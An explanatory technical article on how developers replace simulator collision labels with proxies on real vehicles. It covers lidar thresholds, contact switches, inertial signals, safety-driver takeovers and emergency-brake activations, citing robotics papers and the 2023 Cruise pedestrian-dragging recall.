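# Using range sensors to stand in for collision labels in learned driving policies

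## Why a driving policy loses its collision signal outside the simulator

A learned driving policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into steering and speed commands. A training algorithm adjusts the network until its commands produce good driving. Much of this training takes place in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. The simulator also records, at every moment, whether the vehicle has touched anything. This record, called a collision label, is usually unavailable on a real car.

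Without a label, developers compute a substitute, called a collision proxy, from what the vehicle can measure. The simplest proxy uses a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and applies a penalty whenever the shortest distance falls below a threshold. A proxy records something that tends to accompany contact, such as being very close to a wall, rather than contact itself, so it can be wrong in either direction. A car can pass very close to a wall without touching it, and it can hit a low kerb that the laser beam passes over.

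### Rewards, episodes and range scans

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways to train such a policy. Many times a second, the vehicle acts, the simulator computes what happens next, and the developer's formula turns the result into a single number, the reward. The algorithm searches for the policy that collects the most total reward, counting later rewards somewhat less than immediate ones. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the simplest way to include safety in the formula, which is to give a fixed penalty on any step with a collision and zero on every other step. A lidar robot in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) has a similarly simple reward. It earns 10 for reaching the goal, loses 10 for a collision, and on all other steps earns an amount proportional to its progress. Such a formula contains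 no instructions for avoiding a wall, so the algorithm has to work by trial and error, making commands that led to penalties less likely and commands that led to progress more likely.

Each attempt, or episode, runs from a starting position to some stopping condition. In *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2025), a small racing car's episode stops when the car collides, when it makes no progress along the track for five steps, or after 3,000 steps. The collision label can therefore both trigger the penalty and end the episode, which deprives the policy of any reward it might still have earned. In *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing* (2026), Sivashangaran, Khairnar and colleagues dropped the penalty and kept only the loss of future reward, arguing that an explicit penalty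 makes a racing policy too cautious. Their formula still requires a way to detect collisions. Their policy collided 15,747 times in 20 million simulated steps, which suggests how much damage the same training could do to a physical car.

The RoboRacer, formerly F1TENTH, is a 1:10-scale racing car that many research groups use as a test platform. *RoboRacer Arena* (Clement, Poks and Bartocci, 2026) reports a measured weight of just under 5 kg for its car. The car's lidar sweeps 270 degrees with 1,081 beams about 40 times a second, leaving the other 90 degrees uncovered. Each sweep gives one range scan, which is a list of distances, one for each beam direction. The paper's policy takes in three frames at a time, each with a scan, some values for the car's own state and a set of points on the path ahead. No entry in the scan stands for contact. A short distance shows only that something is near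 the sensor in that direction.

### How a simulator detects a collision

A simulator holds the position and shape of every object, so it can calculate whether any two are touching. *Waymax* (2023), a driving simulator for large-scale research, puts a box around each object as seen from above and counts a collision when two boxes overlap in the same time step. *IGDrivSim* (2024) used Waymax's reward, which subtracts one for every step of overlap and one for every step off the road.

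Simulators that model physical forces offer another method. They calculate the contact force between two bodies pressing against each other and register a collision when it reaches a threshold. *SceneFactory* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a collision when the largest contact force on a vehicle reaches 25 newtons, roughly the weight of a 2.5 kg object. This is a very light touch for the simulated car, which has an 1,800 kg chassis. The first 24 steps after a vehicle appears are ignored, because the vehicle settles onto the ground and would trigger the test with no obstacle near it.

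Jeong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection*, use the same simulation software to train an obstacle-avoiding robot about a metre long. They also skip a short warm-up, here 20 steps, but they count a collision only when the force on the chassis or wheels exceeds 200 newtons. A scrape of 100 newtons would end the episode in SceneFactory but would not be recorded in the robot's training. The collision rate from either simulator therefore depends on how hard a touch its designers chose to count.

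Road edges in SceneFactory are not solid objects, so driving into one produces no force. Zhu and colleagues instead test whether circles approximating the vehicle's outline overlap a road-edge segment. They log an overlap as a separate event, with a penalty of 20, compared with 6 for a collision. Their reported collision rate includes contact between vehicles but not with road edges.

For the small racing car, the choice of simulator slightly changes which events count as collisions, though the car and the penalty stay the same. Clement and colleagues trained one policy in F1TENTH Gym, which detects collisions from the simulated range readings, and another in their own RoboRacer Arena, which adds a contact-force threshold of 1 newton. Both subtract 50 once when a collision occurs.

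The definition of a collision also depends on timing and blame. Driving models often output their planned path as widely spaced points, for example two per second, and *ReactBench-AD* (2026) warns that checking only those points can miss a collision between them or mistake the type of contact. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), which scores how simulated traffic behaves around a self-driving car, counts repeated overlap between the same two vehicles once, and only if the simulated vehicle was at fault. If two cars overlap for three seconds, it counts at most one collision, while the per-step reward in IGDrivSim would subtract a point at every step.

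Sometimes the detector also fails. In *ICSFuzz*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched for such failures in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, by looking for moments when the boxes of two objects overlapped but CARLA's detector reported nothing. In one case, the corner of a car hit the rear wheel of a bicycle and knocked the bicycle over, but CARLA reported no collision. It did report one in another scene with nearly the same positions and speeds. CARLA's developers confirmed the failures. A simulator's collision labels are still far more convenient than anything available on a road, because the same rule runs at every step and a developer can read it. But the labels are worth checking before anyone uses them as the ground truth for judging a proxy.

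### What a real car and a driving log leave out

A real car has no list of the exact shapes and positions of the objects around it. Clement and colleagues' recordings from a physical track included the car's estimated position, wheel speed and steering commands. None of these directly records contact, though a sudden stop might suggest it. Without a touch sensor, the car's data contain no collision label. Severity is even harder to recover. Some simulated rewards scale the penalty with the damage, which Abouelazm and colleagues note is extremely difficult to calculate in real scenarios.

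Driving logs pose a different problem because they contain almost no collisions. *ChauffeurNet* (2018), an early system that learned by imitating recorded driving, had no real collisions in its training data. Its developers added a loss term that measured how much the car's predicted position overlapped other road users' bounding boxes, and they distorted some of the recorded paths to create artificial collisions for that term to measure.

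The boxes in a log are estimates that people or software drew around objects in sensor data. *trajdata* (2023), a common interface to several datasets of recorded traffic, used overlapping boxes to check annotation quality, because neither its developers nor the original annotators could return to the real scene. An overlap usually meant that a box was wrong.

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) measured false collisions in the nuScenes driving dataset. The usual method at the time converted the surroundings into a grid of occupied and free cells. It flagged about 2% of the paths the recording car had driven as collisions, although the car had hit nothing. The results depended heavily on cell size. In one example, 0.1 m cells gave the right answer and 0.5 m cells gave a false collision. With 0.6 m cells, the false collision rate in the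 training data was 4.8%.

So the same overlap calculation can yield a collision label in Waymax but only a proxy for one in a driving log. Waymax's objects are the boxes themselves, so two overlapping boxes have collided. The boxes in a log represent real cars and people, so an overlap is fallible evidence that they touched.

### Uses of a safety signal

Whether a developer has to build a proxy for the collision signal on the real vehicle depends on what the signal is for. Training in simulation does not require one, since the collision label is available at every step. Many developers add one anyway, because a policy learns little about caution from a penalty on contact. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that such a penalty gives a drive full of narrow escapes the same score as a drive that keeps its distance. Jeong and colleagues subtract 30 for a collision and also apply a proximity penalty,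 which grows as the nearest obstacle in the robot's path comes closer than about 3 metres. The small racing car's training similarly combines the one-off collision penalty of 50 with a reward that depends on how much room the car has.

In a zero-shot deployment, the developer copies the trained network onto the car and does no further training there, so the reward is used only in the simulator. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), who moved a policy from CARLA to a full-size Ford van in *Sim2Real-AD*, discard the whole reward computation once training ends and run only the policy on the road. The network turns observations into commands and has no input for a reward. The collision penalty affects its driving only through the weights learned in training, which tend to make the car slow down or turn when a scan resembles those that preceded collisions in simulation. If real scans look different,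 there is no penalty to correct the policy. *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (2026), which aims at zero-shot transfer to a RoboRacer car, adds random noise to the simulated scans so that the policy has at least been trained on imperfect readings.

Clement and colleagues ran policies from two simulators on a physical car, without a reward signal. The policy from F1TENTH Gym crashed after 9, 8 and 3 laps at speed commands of 3, 4 and 5 metres per second, all well above the 1.5 used in training. The policy from RoboRacer Arena finished every run without a crash, but drove more slowly relative to its target speeds. Its caution may come from that simulator's stricter collision test, its more detailed vehicle physics or both, and the experiment did not separate them. In a zero-shot deployment the network has stopped learning, so a crash does not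 change it. The policy therefore needs no collision proxy on the vehicle, though its developer may have used one during training.

This changes when the policy keeps learning on the vehicle, because the algorithm needs a reward or a cost at every step to adjust the network, and the simulator is no longer there to supply it. In its real race-car experiments, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) computes the cost from the car's position, the known positions and sizes of the obstacles, and the car's kinetic energy, so a hard collision has a higher cost than a light one. This doesn't require a sensor that detects impacts, but it does require knowing in advance where every obstacle is. If the small lidar car is driving in a corridor with no map and some chairs that people keep moving, the range scan is the obvious remaining source for the cost.

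Labelling recorded data also requires a proxy from real sensors, but it can be computed after the drive. *Time-to-Collision Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance Using Pretrained Vision Models for Robots* (2026) took lidar recordings from a walking robot and calculated, for every point in each frame, how long the robot would take to reach it if the current motion continued. If the shortest time in a frame was under one second, the frame was labelled with the direction the robot should dodge. At the robot's usual speed of about 1 metre per second, that leaves roughly a metre of room. The paper calls these labels "ground truth", which is reasonable for testing whether a camera system reproduces the lidar result. But the labels record predicted contacts, so a robot that stopped in time would get the same label as one that didn't. Someone with an hour of RoboRacer scans could search them for close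 passes in the same way, with the same limitation.

Monitoring a deployed vehicle requires a proxy that runs on board in real time, even when the policy is no longer learning. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes a home robot controlled by a person, but the robot's monitor would work much the same with a learned policy. The monitor continuously finds the shortest lidar distance in the path ahead of the robot and behind it, and slows the robot as that distance shrinks, until it stops. A rule that overrides a policy's commands in this way is called a safety filter.

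Scoring a policy doesn't require a proxy at first, because a person standing beside the track can count the small car's crashes over ten laps. Over months of driving with nobody watching, the count has to come from the car's own data, which requires a proxy if the car has no contact sensor. Reusing the training proxy is risky because a policy that has learned to stay just outside a distance threshold will score well on that threshold even if the threshold is in the wrong place.

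## Choosing what will stand in for a collision on a real vehicle

Several kinds of measurement can provide a collision signal on a real vehicle, and the biggest practical difference between them is whether the vehicle has to hit something first. A bumper switch records real contacts, but each one can damage the car. A short lidar range, or a safety driver taking the wheel, can give a signal before any damage occurs, but it will also count moments when the car would not have hit anything.

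| Signal | What it detects | What it misses or gets wrong | Needs contact? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact switch | Pressure where the switch sits | Contact elsewhere on the body; very light touches | Yes | Damage, and a reset after each hit |
| Inertial sensor | A jolt, or a sudden loss of motion | Light scrapes; rough ground can resemble an impact | Yes | Damage, though the sensor is cheap |
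| Short lidar range | A surface near the sensor | Objects outside the beams; counts grass and safe close passes | No | A lidar, and a threshold to tune |
| Leaving a mapped area | The estimated position crossing a known boundary | Anything missing from the map; positioning errors | No | A map and accurate positioning |
| Distance or overlap between object boxes | Two boxes coming close or meeting | Objects with no box; boxes of the wrong size | No | Object tracking, or labelled logs |
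| Emergency-brake activation | A predicted collision on the present course | Whatever the brake's own sensors miss; counts false alarms | No | A working emergency brake |
| Human takeover | A supervisor's judgement that the driving is going wrong | Dangers the supervisor overlooks; counts unrelated takeovers | No | A person's constant attention |

### Contact switches on a car that can afford to crash

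Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, let a radio-controlled car learn about obstacles by driving into them. The car was 1:10 scale, like the RoboRacer, and carried a webcam and a set of limit switches on its front. These small mechanical switches change state when pressed. Each run ended when the car hit something or had driven for five seconds, and then a person carried it back to a starting point. Each experiment took about 15 minutes of driving.

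The switches supplied the labels for a network that predicted collisions. The researchers cut the recorded driving into two-second sequences and labelled a sequence as a collision if a switch had registered one during it. The network estimated the probability of a collision from a webcam image and a planned series of commands. The car chose its commands by weighing that probability, multiplied by the square of its speed, against the goal of driving at 1.2 metres per second. In one version, the researchers also raised the estimate wherever the network was uncertain, so that the car would slow down in unfamiliar situations and its early crashes would be gentle.

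By the end of training, the car completed almost 70% of its runs without a collision, with or without the allowance for uncertainty. The allowance cut the number of crashes above 0.6 metres per second by 13%, although that figure comes from only two experiments per version. Crashing in about three runs out of ten is tolerable at this scale, but it would not be in a car carrying a passenger.

If the switches are only on the front, a car that clips a chair leg with its rear wheel produces no collision label, and the training data will show a safe turn. A developer copying this design would want switches, or a bumper that presses on them, all the way round.

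The same researchers also trained a small drone. They considered crashes too damaging for it, so a human pilot took over whenever one seemed imminent, and the algorithm counted every intervention as a collision. The learning method was the same, but the drone's labels were based on the pilot's predictions. If the pilot intervened early, the algorithm counted a collision that might never have happened.

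### Why BADGR needed both lidar and inertial readings

In *BADGR*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) set out to build a robot that could collect and label its own data with little human help. The robot, which weighed 17 kg and was about half a metre long, drove semi-randomly for 34 hours in an urban area and 8 hours off road, and software labelled the recordings afterwards. In the urban area, the software marked a collision when the lidar measured an obstacle close by. Off road, it marked one when the inertial measurement unit recorded a sudden drop in both acceleration and rotation.

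The researchers looked for a drop rather than a jolt because they wanted to know when an obstacle had stopped the robot, and a robot crossing rough ground shakes constantly until it gets stuck. A lasting drop is also easier to find in slow recordings. Their software kept only four readings per second, so a brief jolt could fall between two readings.

Neither signal would have worked well in both places. In the urban area, inertial readings could have detected a collision with a wall only after it happened, and the researchers used the lidar there to avoid damaging property. Off road, the lidar registered grass as an obstacle. With lidar labels, the robot would have recorded collisions while driving freely through a field, and the network would have learned to avoid grass it could cross.

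The tests included a robot that steered by lidar alone, which shows how such an error affects driving. In the urban area, it and the robot running the learned policy each reached the goal in all 25 runs. Off road, tall grass sometimes surrounded the lidar robot, and it turned in a full circle without detecting a way out. The robot running the learned policy, which steered by camera, drove through the grass and almost always reached the goal.

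The labels were also good enough to correct a failing policy. In a new area, the policy at first collided in every trial. The robot then gathered three more hours of self-labelled data there, and the researchers retrained the network on the old and new data together. After that, the policy reached the goal every time. All these tests took place among stationary obstacles, so they don't show how well either signal works near pedestrians or other traffic.

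Using two signals makes collision counts harder to interpret. In BADGR's urban data, a collision means that the robot came close to something, while in its off-road data it means that the robot got stuck. Both are worth avoiding, but a developer can't compare the two rates to conclude that one place was more dangerous. The safest practice is to store the name of the signal with each label.

### Whether a full-size car knows that it has hit something

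Commercial self-driving cars carry far more sensors than these robots, as well as software for detecting collisions. A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 suggests that they may still fail to identify a collision correctly. A human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 6 metres.

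Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with the US road-safety regulator, traced this response to the company's "Collision Detection Subsystem". This software detects a collision and chooses the car's response, based partly on who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. Cruise stated that the software had "inaccurately characterized the collision as a lateral collision". It therefore commanded the car to pull over when the car should have stayed where it was. The recall covered the software in 950 vehicles, and Cruise warned that the fault could arise when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path.

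So the car registered a collision but got its location wrong. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, explains why, drawing on a technical investigation that Cruise commissioned. The software diagnosed the impact partly from its tracking of nearby objects just beforehand, and at that distance the car's own body hid much of the pedestrian from the lidar. The software last correctly classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact.

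The car's software then did not detect that the contact was continuing, and the car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. About two seconds later, one of its front wheels began to spin because the pedestrian's body was resisting the car's motion. The car responded to the wheel slip by slowing gradually to a final stop, 8.8 seconds after first hitting her, but *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) notes that the software did not identify the cause of the slip.

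A yes-or-no collision label would have been correct at the moment of impact, and that might be all a training penalty needs. But choosing what to do next also required knowing where the person was and whether the car was still touching her. Developers who use a production car's collision record as ground truth should therefore check which of these facts it contains.

They also shouldn't expect ordinary test drives to reveal every error in it. Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this subsystem once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It reached that estimate after about three weeks of searching old driving data and running simulations.

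### Takeovers by a human driver

A safety driver can stand in for a collision label by taking control before the car hits anything. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) used this method to teach a two-seat electric car to follow a 250-metre stretch of road using a single camera. The reward at each moment was the car's forward speed, and the episode ended when the safety driver took control. Speed added up over time is distance, so the policy was trained to travel as far as possible without a takeover.

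Like Sivashangaran and colleagues' racing formula, this one has no collision penalty and relies on the loss of future reward. A driver takeover causes that loss without a crash. In these experiments, the driver took over when the car had left its lane and could no longer recover.

But drivers also take over for reasons that have nothing to do with the policy. On this road, a common reason was that someone else needed to use it. If the algorithm had treated those takeovers as failures, it would have learned to avoid whatever the car was doing at the time. Kendall and colleagues therefore gave the driver an "undo" command, which discarded the episode and restored the network to its earlier state. Any system that learns from takeovers needs something similar, even if only a button for recording the reason.

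The driver's temperament is harder to correct for. A nervous driver will intervene at a distance that a relaxed one accepts, so what the policy learns depends on who is in the seat. Some caution may help, since Kendall and colleagues found in their simulator that ending episodes conservatively produced a better policy. If several people share the supervision, they should agree beforehand on when to step in.

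*From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy directly on a real unmanned ground vehicle without a reward formula. It gets more information out of each human takeover than earlier methods by storing both the human's command and the command the policy proposed. A second network is trained to assign a value of 1 to the human's command and −1 to the rejected one. For moments without a takeover, this network bases its value on the estimate for the following moment, so low values spread backwards to the situations that tend to lead to takeovers. The policy learns to choose commands with high values.

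In the 2018 experiment, a takeover signalled only that the drive had ended. Here it also identifies a bad command and supplies a better one. However, Li and colleagues allow the human to intervene for poor decisions as well as dangerous ones, and the rejected command gets −1 in both cases. This may produce a good driving policy, but nobody could use the labels to count near-crashes. The method is also demanding for the supervisor, who does most of the driving in the early stages.

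### Emergency braking as a warning

An emergency brake can do part of the supervisor's job automatically. In *SAFER*, Srouji, Thomas and colleagues (2022) trained an indoor robot to correct a human operator's commands, and penalised it whenever its emergency brake came on. The operator sometimes tried to crash the robot during training, but the brake prevented most of the damage.

The brake came on when the robot's predicted path met an obstacle within a time of

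t = r + v / 2a

where r is the reaction time of 0.1 seconds, v is the robot's speed and a is its maximum deceleration. A robot braking from speed v needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, which is the distance it would cover at a constant speed in v/2a seconds. The formula therefore checks whether an obstacle lies within the distance the robot needs to react and stop. At 0.5 metres per second, with an assumed deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, that distance is 17.5 cm. Unlike a fixed lidar threshold, it grows with speed.

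The reward subtracted 35 for each brake activation, and smaller amounts for driving slowly, departing from the operator's command or passing close to obstacles. To compare several versions of the system, the researchers then had an expert drive the robot around an office for an hour with each. They counted real collisions separately from brake activations, so we can compare the proxy with the event it stands for.

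With no protection, the robot had 14 collisions. With the emergency brake alone, it had 4 collisions and 27 activations, while the full system had 1 collision and 3 activations. Two intermediate versions fell between these results, and the versions with fewer activations always had fewer collisions. The order was the same in a ten-minute test in which the operator tried to crash. This is encouraging for using brake activations to rank policies, although the collision counts are very small.

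The activations were a poor substitute for the collision count. Some of the 27 must have prevented a crash, but others may have been false alarms, which the researchers acknowledge can happen. The brake also sometimes failed to prevent contact, as in the four collisions. It did particularly badly when a person walked straight towards the robot, with collisions in 9 of 30 trials where it was the only protection. The system treated obstacles as stationary, and stopping does little to prevent a collision with an obstacle that keeps approaching.

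False alarms also affect full-size cars. In a 2024 recall filing covering 1,194 vehicles, Cruise reported that its cars could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist suddenly approached from behind. Possible causes included a wrong prediction of the other road user's path and a mistaken response to an unrelated risk ahead. A policy learning from those events would have been penalized for the software's mistakes.

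A missed obstacle is worse, because the policy may learn to drive towards it. If neither the policy nor the brake can detect a glass door, the robot can hit the door at full speed without triggering the brake, and the crash won't be labelled as a collision. Srouji and colleagues added ultrasonic sensors to their robot to detect glass, and fed the readings to both the brake and the policy.

### Object boxes and maps for recorded driving

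None of these methods helps a developer who has only a log of careful human driving. The developers of *ChauffeurNet* had about 60 days of it. To compute their overlap loss, they divided the scene into 20 cm cells and calculated

loss = (1/N) × Σ B × O

where N is the number of cells, B is the predicted probability that the car will cover a cell, and O is 1 if another object covers the cell and 0 if not. A slight overlap gives a small loss and a large one gives a bigger loss, so the training algorithm can tell which way to shift the path. A yes-or-no collision label doesn't provide that information.

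A second loss used the same calculation for leaving the road, with O set to 1 in every cell the map marked as off the road. This loss penalises a car for being about to climb a kerb, even if the kerb is too low for a lidar beam to hit. It can't penalise a car for being about to hit a parked van, because the van isn't on the map.

Both losses have little effect on ordinary logs once the policy has learned to stay near the human driver's path, since the human hit nothing, so the developers needed the artificial collisions described earlier. They shifted the middle of a recorded path by up to half a metre along each axis, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and joined this new position to the original start and end with a smooth curve. Some of the new paths ran into other vehicles or off the road.

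Even with the extra losses, the policy collided in about half of 20 simulated attempts to pass a parked car, much like the policy trained without them. Halving the weight on imitating the human driver didn't solve the problem either. The collision rate fell to 10% only when the developers switched off the imitation losses for a random half of the training examples. A collision proxy can be accurate and still have little influence on the policy if another training loss outweighs it.

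### A rule for choosing

A reasonable rule is to use real contact if the vehicle and its surroundings can safely withstand it, and otherwise to use the earliest warning whose false alarms a person can recognise and remove.

Contact switches around the body suit a RoboRacer learning at low speed between foam barriers. If the same car is driving among people's legs or expensive furniture, it needs a signal that comes before contact. A short lidar reading is the obvious choice in a corridor with solid walls, where nearly everything close to the car is something it shouldn't touch. In long grass, inertial readings are a better choice, provided the car drives slowly enough that getting stuck does no harm.

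A full-size car learning on a road needs a safety driver anyway, so using takeovers to stand in for collisions adds little work, provided that the driver records the reason for each one. Emergency-brake activations are a useful addition if the car already has a brake that works independently of the policy. For recorded driving, developers usually choose between object boxes and a map, depending on whether they worry more about hitting other road users or leaving the road.

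Whichever signal the policy learns from, it helps to record a second one that can fail in different ways. A RoboRacer trained with a lidar penalty could still carry a few contact switches, including some at the rear, where its lidar has no coverage. If a switch closes while the lidar shows plenty of room, the developer has found a collision that the proxy missed.

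## Computing a collision proxy from a range scan

Tai, Paolo and Liu (2017), in *Virtual-to-real Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the simplest range-based proxy to train a Turtlebot, a small indoor robot with a round base, to reach targets without a map. The robot received a negative reward, and the episode ended, whenever

min(r) < c

where r stands for the distances in the scan and c is a constant. The policy used only ten distances from each scan, at fixed angles between 90 degrees left and 90 degrees right, and the collision test used the same ten. After about 20 hours of training in a simulator, the policy drove a real Turtlebot around an office without hitting anything.

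This was an easy case for the rule. If a lidar sits at the centre of a round robot, every contact gives the same range, so one constant fits the whole body. The Turtlebot also drove at no more than 0.5 m/s and never reversed, because its lidar didn't cover the area behind it. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), a paper on attacks against robot policies, applies the same rule to an even slower robot, declaring a collision when the shortest of 36 readings falls below 0.16 m and ignoring the first two steps of each episode. At its top speed of 0.22 m/s, with ten scans a second, that robot moves only about 2 cm between scans, so it can't get far past the threshold before the next one.

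Using so few beams leaves gaps. If Tai and colleagues' ten beams were evenly spaced, neighbouring beams would be 20 degrees apart, and a table leg 5 cm thick could fit between them 20 cm from the lidar. A RoboRacer's lidar has four beams per degree, so gaps are a much smaller problem than the shape of the car.

### One threshold on a rectangular car

Suppose a car is 0.50 m long and 0.30 m wide, with a lidar on its centre line 0.10 m behind the front bumper. The lidar covers 270 degrees, or 135 degrees to each side of straight ahead. A developer sets the threshold at 0.15 m, and the car touches a thin post.

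| Where the post touches | Beam angle | Range at contact | Result with a 0.15 m threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the front bumper | 0° | 0.10 m | Triggers 0.05 m before contact |
| Front corner | 56° | 0.18 m | Missed |
| Side, level with the lidar | 90° | 0.15 m | Reaches the threshold exactly at contact |
| Halfway along the side | 135° | 0.21 m | Missed |
| Rear corner | 159° | 0.43 m, if a beam pointed there | Outside the scan |

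The rule detects a post that hits the front bumper within 11 cm of the centre line, but misses one that hits the outer 4 cm at either end. Along the side, a post reaches the threshold only when it is exactly level with the lidar. A long wall is easier to detect because some part of it is usually level with the lidar.

Raising the threshold to just over 0.18 m would cover the front corners, but it would then trigger when the car was still 8 cm from an obstacle in front or 3 cm from one at the side. In a narrow corridor, the proxy could then record repeated collisions during safe driving. No threshold can detect a post that touches only the rear half of the car, because no beam reaches it.

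### Measuring only along the path

The monitor in *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* improves on the minimum-range test in two ways. It considers only the scan points in a corridor centred on the robot's heading, and it subtracts the distance between the lidar and the edge of the chassis. It then multiplies the robot's speed by

(d − offset) / slowdown distance

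limited to between 0 and 1, where d is the shortest distance in the corridor and the offset is the lidar-to-chassis distance. If the example car used this formula with a slowdown distance of 0.30 m, a wall 0.25 m ahead of the lidar would halve its speed. The speed would reach zero when the bumper met the wall.

The corridor lets a vehicle drive close beside a wall without slowing down. But a turning vehicle can swing its body outside a straight corridor. The monitor also limits only forward and backward speed, so it wouldn't stop the home robot from turning into a chair. On a car, the developer could curve the corridor to match the current steering angle.

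Subtracting a single offset also gives the wrong clearance if d is the full length of a beam. When a post touches the example car's front corner, subtracting 0.10 m from the 0.18 m range leaves an apparent clearance of 0.08 m instead of zero. A car needs a different correction for each beam, and the readings need some cleaning before they are corrected.

### Removing bad readings and reflections from the car

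When a beam hits nothing, the scan still has an entry for it, and the value depends on the software. In *Case Study* (2019), which analysed the safety of a small racing car steered by a neural network, the entry is the maximum range. Weber AGV's *AEB Theory of Operation*, a lab guide to automatic emergency braking, warns students to expect infinite values and "not a number" entries. A "not a number" entry can disable the proxy without any error message. In NumPy, a common Python numerical library, the ordinary minimum of a list containing one is also "not a number", and checking whether that is below the threshold returns false.

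The usual remedy is to discard every value outside the sensor's stated limits, as Mangharam recommends in *Automatic Emergency Braking*, a lecture for the F1TENTH course. But an object closer than the lidar's minimum range may then disappear from the scan just as the car touches it.

If a whole scan is missing, the developer also has to choose a reward for that step. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses zero, so that sensor glitches don't corrupt what the policy learns. A zero reward is safer than recording a collision, but the robot normally earns a small reward for moving, which it loses when a scan is missing.

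Some beams may hit parts of the car itself, such as an antenna or a loose cable. The developer can find these beams by recording scans in an open space and looking for short distances that never change. Permanently excluding them creates a blind spot. A mast 2 cm thick and 10 cm from the lidar blocks about 11 degrees, or 46 beams on a RoboRacer, enough to hide an object 20 cm wide 1 metre away.

Discarding every reading that falls inside the car's outline would avoid this step but delete real contacts. A wall touching the example car's bumper is 0.10 m from the lidar, and ordinary noise will make about half the readings slightly shorter than that.

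### Subtracting the body along each beam

Let s(θ) be the distance from the lidar to the edge of the car along a beam at angle θ from straight ahead. For the example car, using the same values on the left and right,

s(θ) = 0.10 / cos θ, for angles up to 56°

s(θ) = 0.15 / sin θ, for angles from 56° to 135°

The first line applies to beams that cross the front bumper and the second to beams that cross the side. The developer computes these values once and subtracts them from every scan. The result, r − s(θ), is the clearance along the beam. It is zero when an object touches any part of the body that the scan covers, so one threshold represents the same clearance at the bumper, the corner and the side.

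The distance from the lidar to the edge of the car has to be subtracted from each range before taking the minimum. If the car's body extends 0.10 m ahead of the lidar and 0.15 m to its side, a wall 0.30 m ahead of the lidar leaves 0.20 m of clearance, while a wall 0.32 m to the side leaves only 0.17 m. The minimum range is to the wall ahead, but the car is closer to the wall beside it.

The correction can only be as accurate as the measurements of the car. F1TENTH's *Advanced Information* lists a simulator setting for the distance from the lidar to the rear axle, which is easy to mistake for the distance from the lidar to a bumper. A developer can check the table of s(θ) values by holding a flat board against several parts of the car and confirming that the computed clearance is near zero.

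Near a corner of the car, clearance along a beam can slightly exceed the true clearance. If a post is 10 cm ahead of the example car's front corner and 5 cm to its side, the clearance is 14 cm along the beam, but the true clearance is 11 cm. The difference vanishes at contact, so it hardly affects a collision test. If the distance itself matters, the developer can convert each reading into a point and calculate that point's distance from the car's rectangle.

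### Taking the minimum or averaging the lowest readings

The minimum over all beams registers an obstacle even if only one beam hits it, but a single falsely short reading can also make it wrong. Noise makes the minimum too short on average. F1TENTH's *Laser Scan Simulator Models* adds noise with a default standard deviation of 1 cm to the simulated readings. With that noise, if 100 beams hit a flat wall at nearly the same clearance, the smallest measured clearance will typically be about 2.5 cm too short.

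Averaging the lowest few readings protects against a single false one. If one beam gives a clearance of 2 cm and the next four give 50 cm, the minimum falls below a 15 cm threshold, but the average of the five is about 40 cm and doesn't. Ordinary noise still biases the average low, because the lowest readings tend to be ones that noise has shortened. With 100 beams on the flat wall, the average of the lowest five is about 2 cm too short.

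Averaging the lowest readings makes the proxy less sensitive to thin objects. Suppose a developer averages the lowest 1% of a RoboRacer scan, or 11 beams. A post 2 cm wide at 1 metre reflects only about five of them. If everything else is 3 metres away, the average is about 2.1 metres, so the post seems twice as far away as it is. At 20 cm, the same post reflects more than 20 beams, and the average is accurate. The average is more reliable for detecting contact than for giving an early warning. With Tai and colleagues' ten beams, it would be a poor choice at any distance, since a chair leg might reflect only one.

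Another option is to use the fifth-lowest reading, which can ignore up to four false readings but also misses any real object that reflects fewer than five beams.

### Time to collision for each beam

Clearance doesn't take speed into account. Mangharam gives the example of a car that has already stopped at a junction, which a distance rule could still class as unsafe. Time to collision avoids this by dividing the clearance by the closing speed. For a stationary obstacle and a car moving straight ahead at speed v, the value for each beam is

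t(θ) = (r − s(θ)) / (v cos θ)

The term v cos θ is the car's speed along the beam. It is zero at 90 degrees, so the developer skips that beam and any beam whose range isn't shrinking, then takes the smallest of the remaining times.

At 2.4 metres per second, the closing speed along a beam at 60 degrees is 1.2 metres per second. If the clearance along that beam is 0.30 m, the time to collision is 0.25 seconds. Weber AGV's formula doesn't subtract the 0.17 m of the beam that the body takes up, so it would give 0.39 seconds.

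Measuring from the wrong point can also change which crashes look most dangerous. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) searched simulated motorway traffic for dangerous situations, using time to collision measured from the car's centre. A car's sides are closer to its centre than its bumpers are, so sideswipes reached lower values than frontal or rear collisions. This partly explains why the situations rated most dangerous included many sideswipes.

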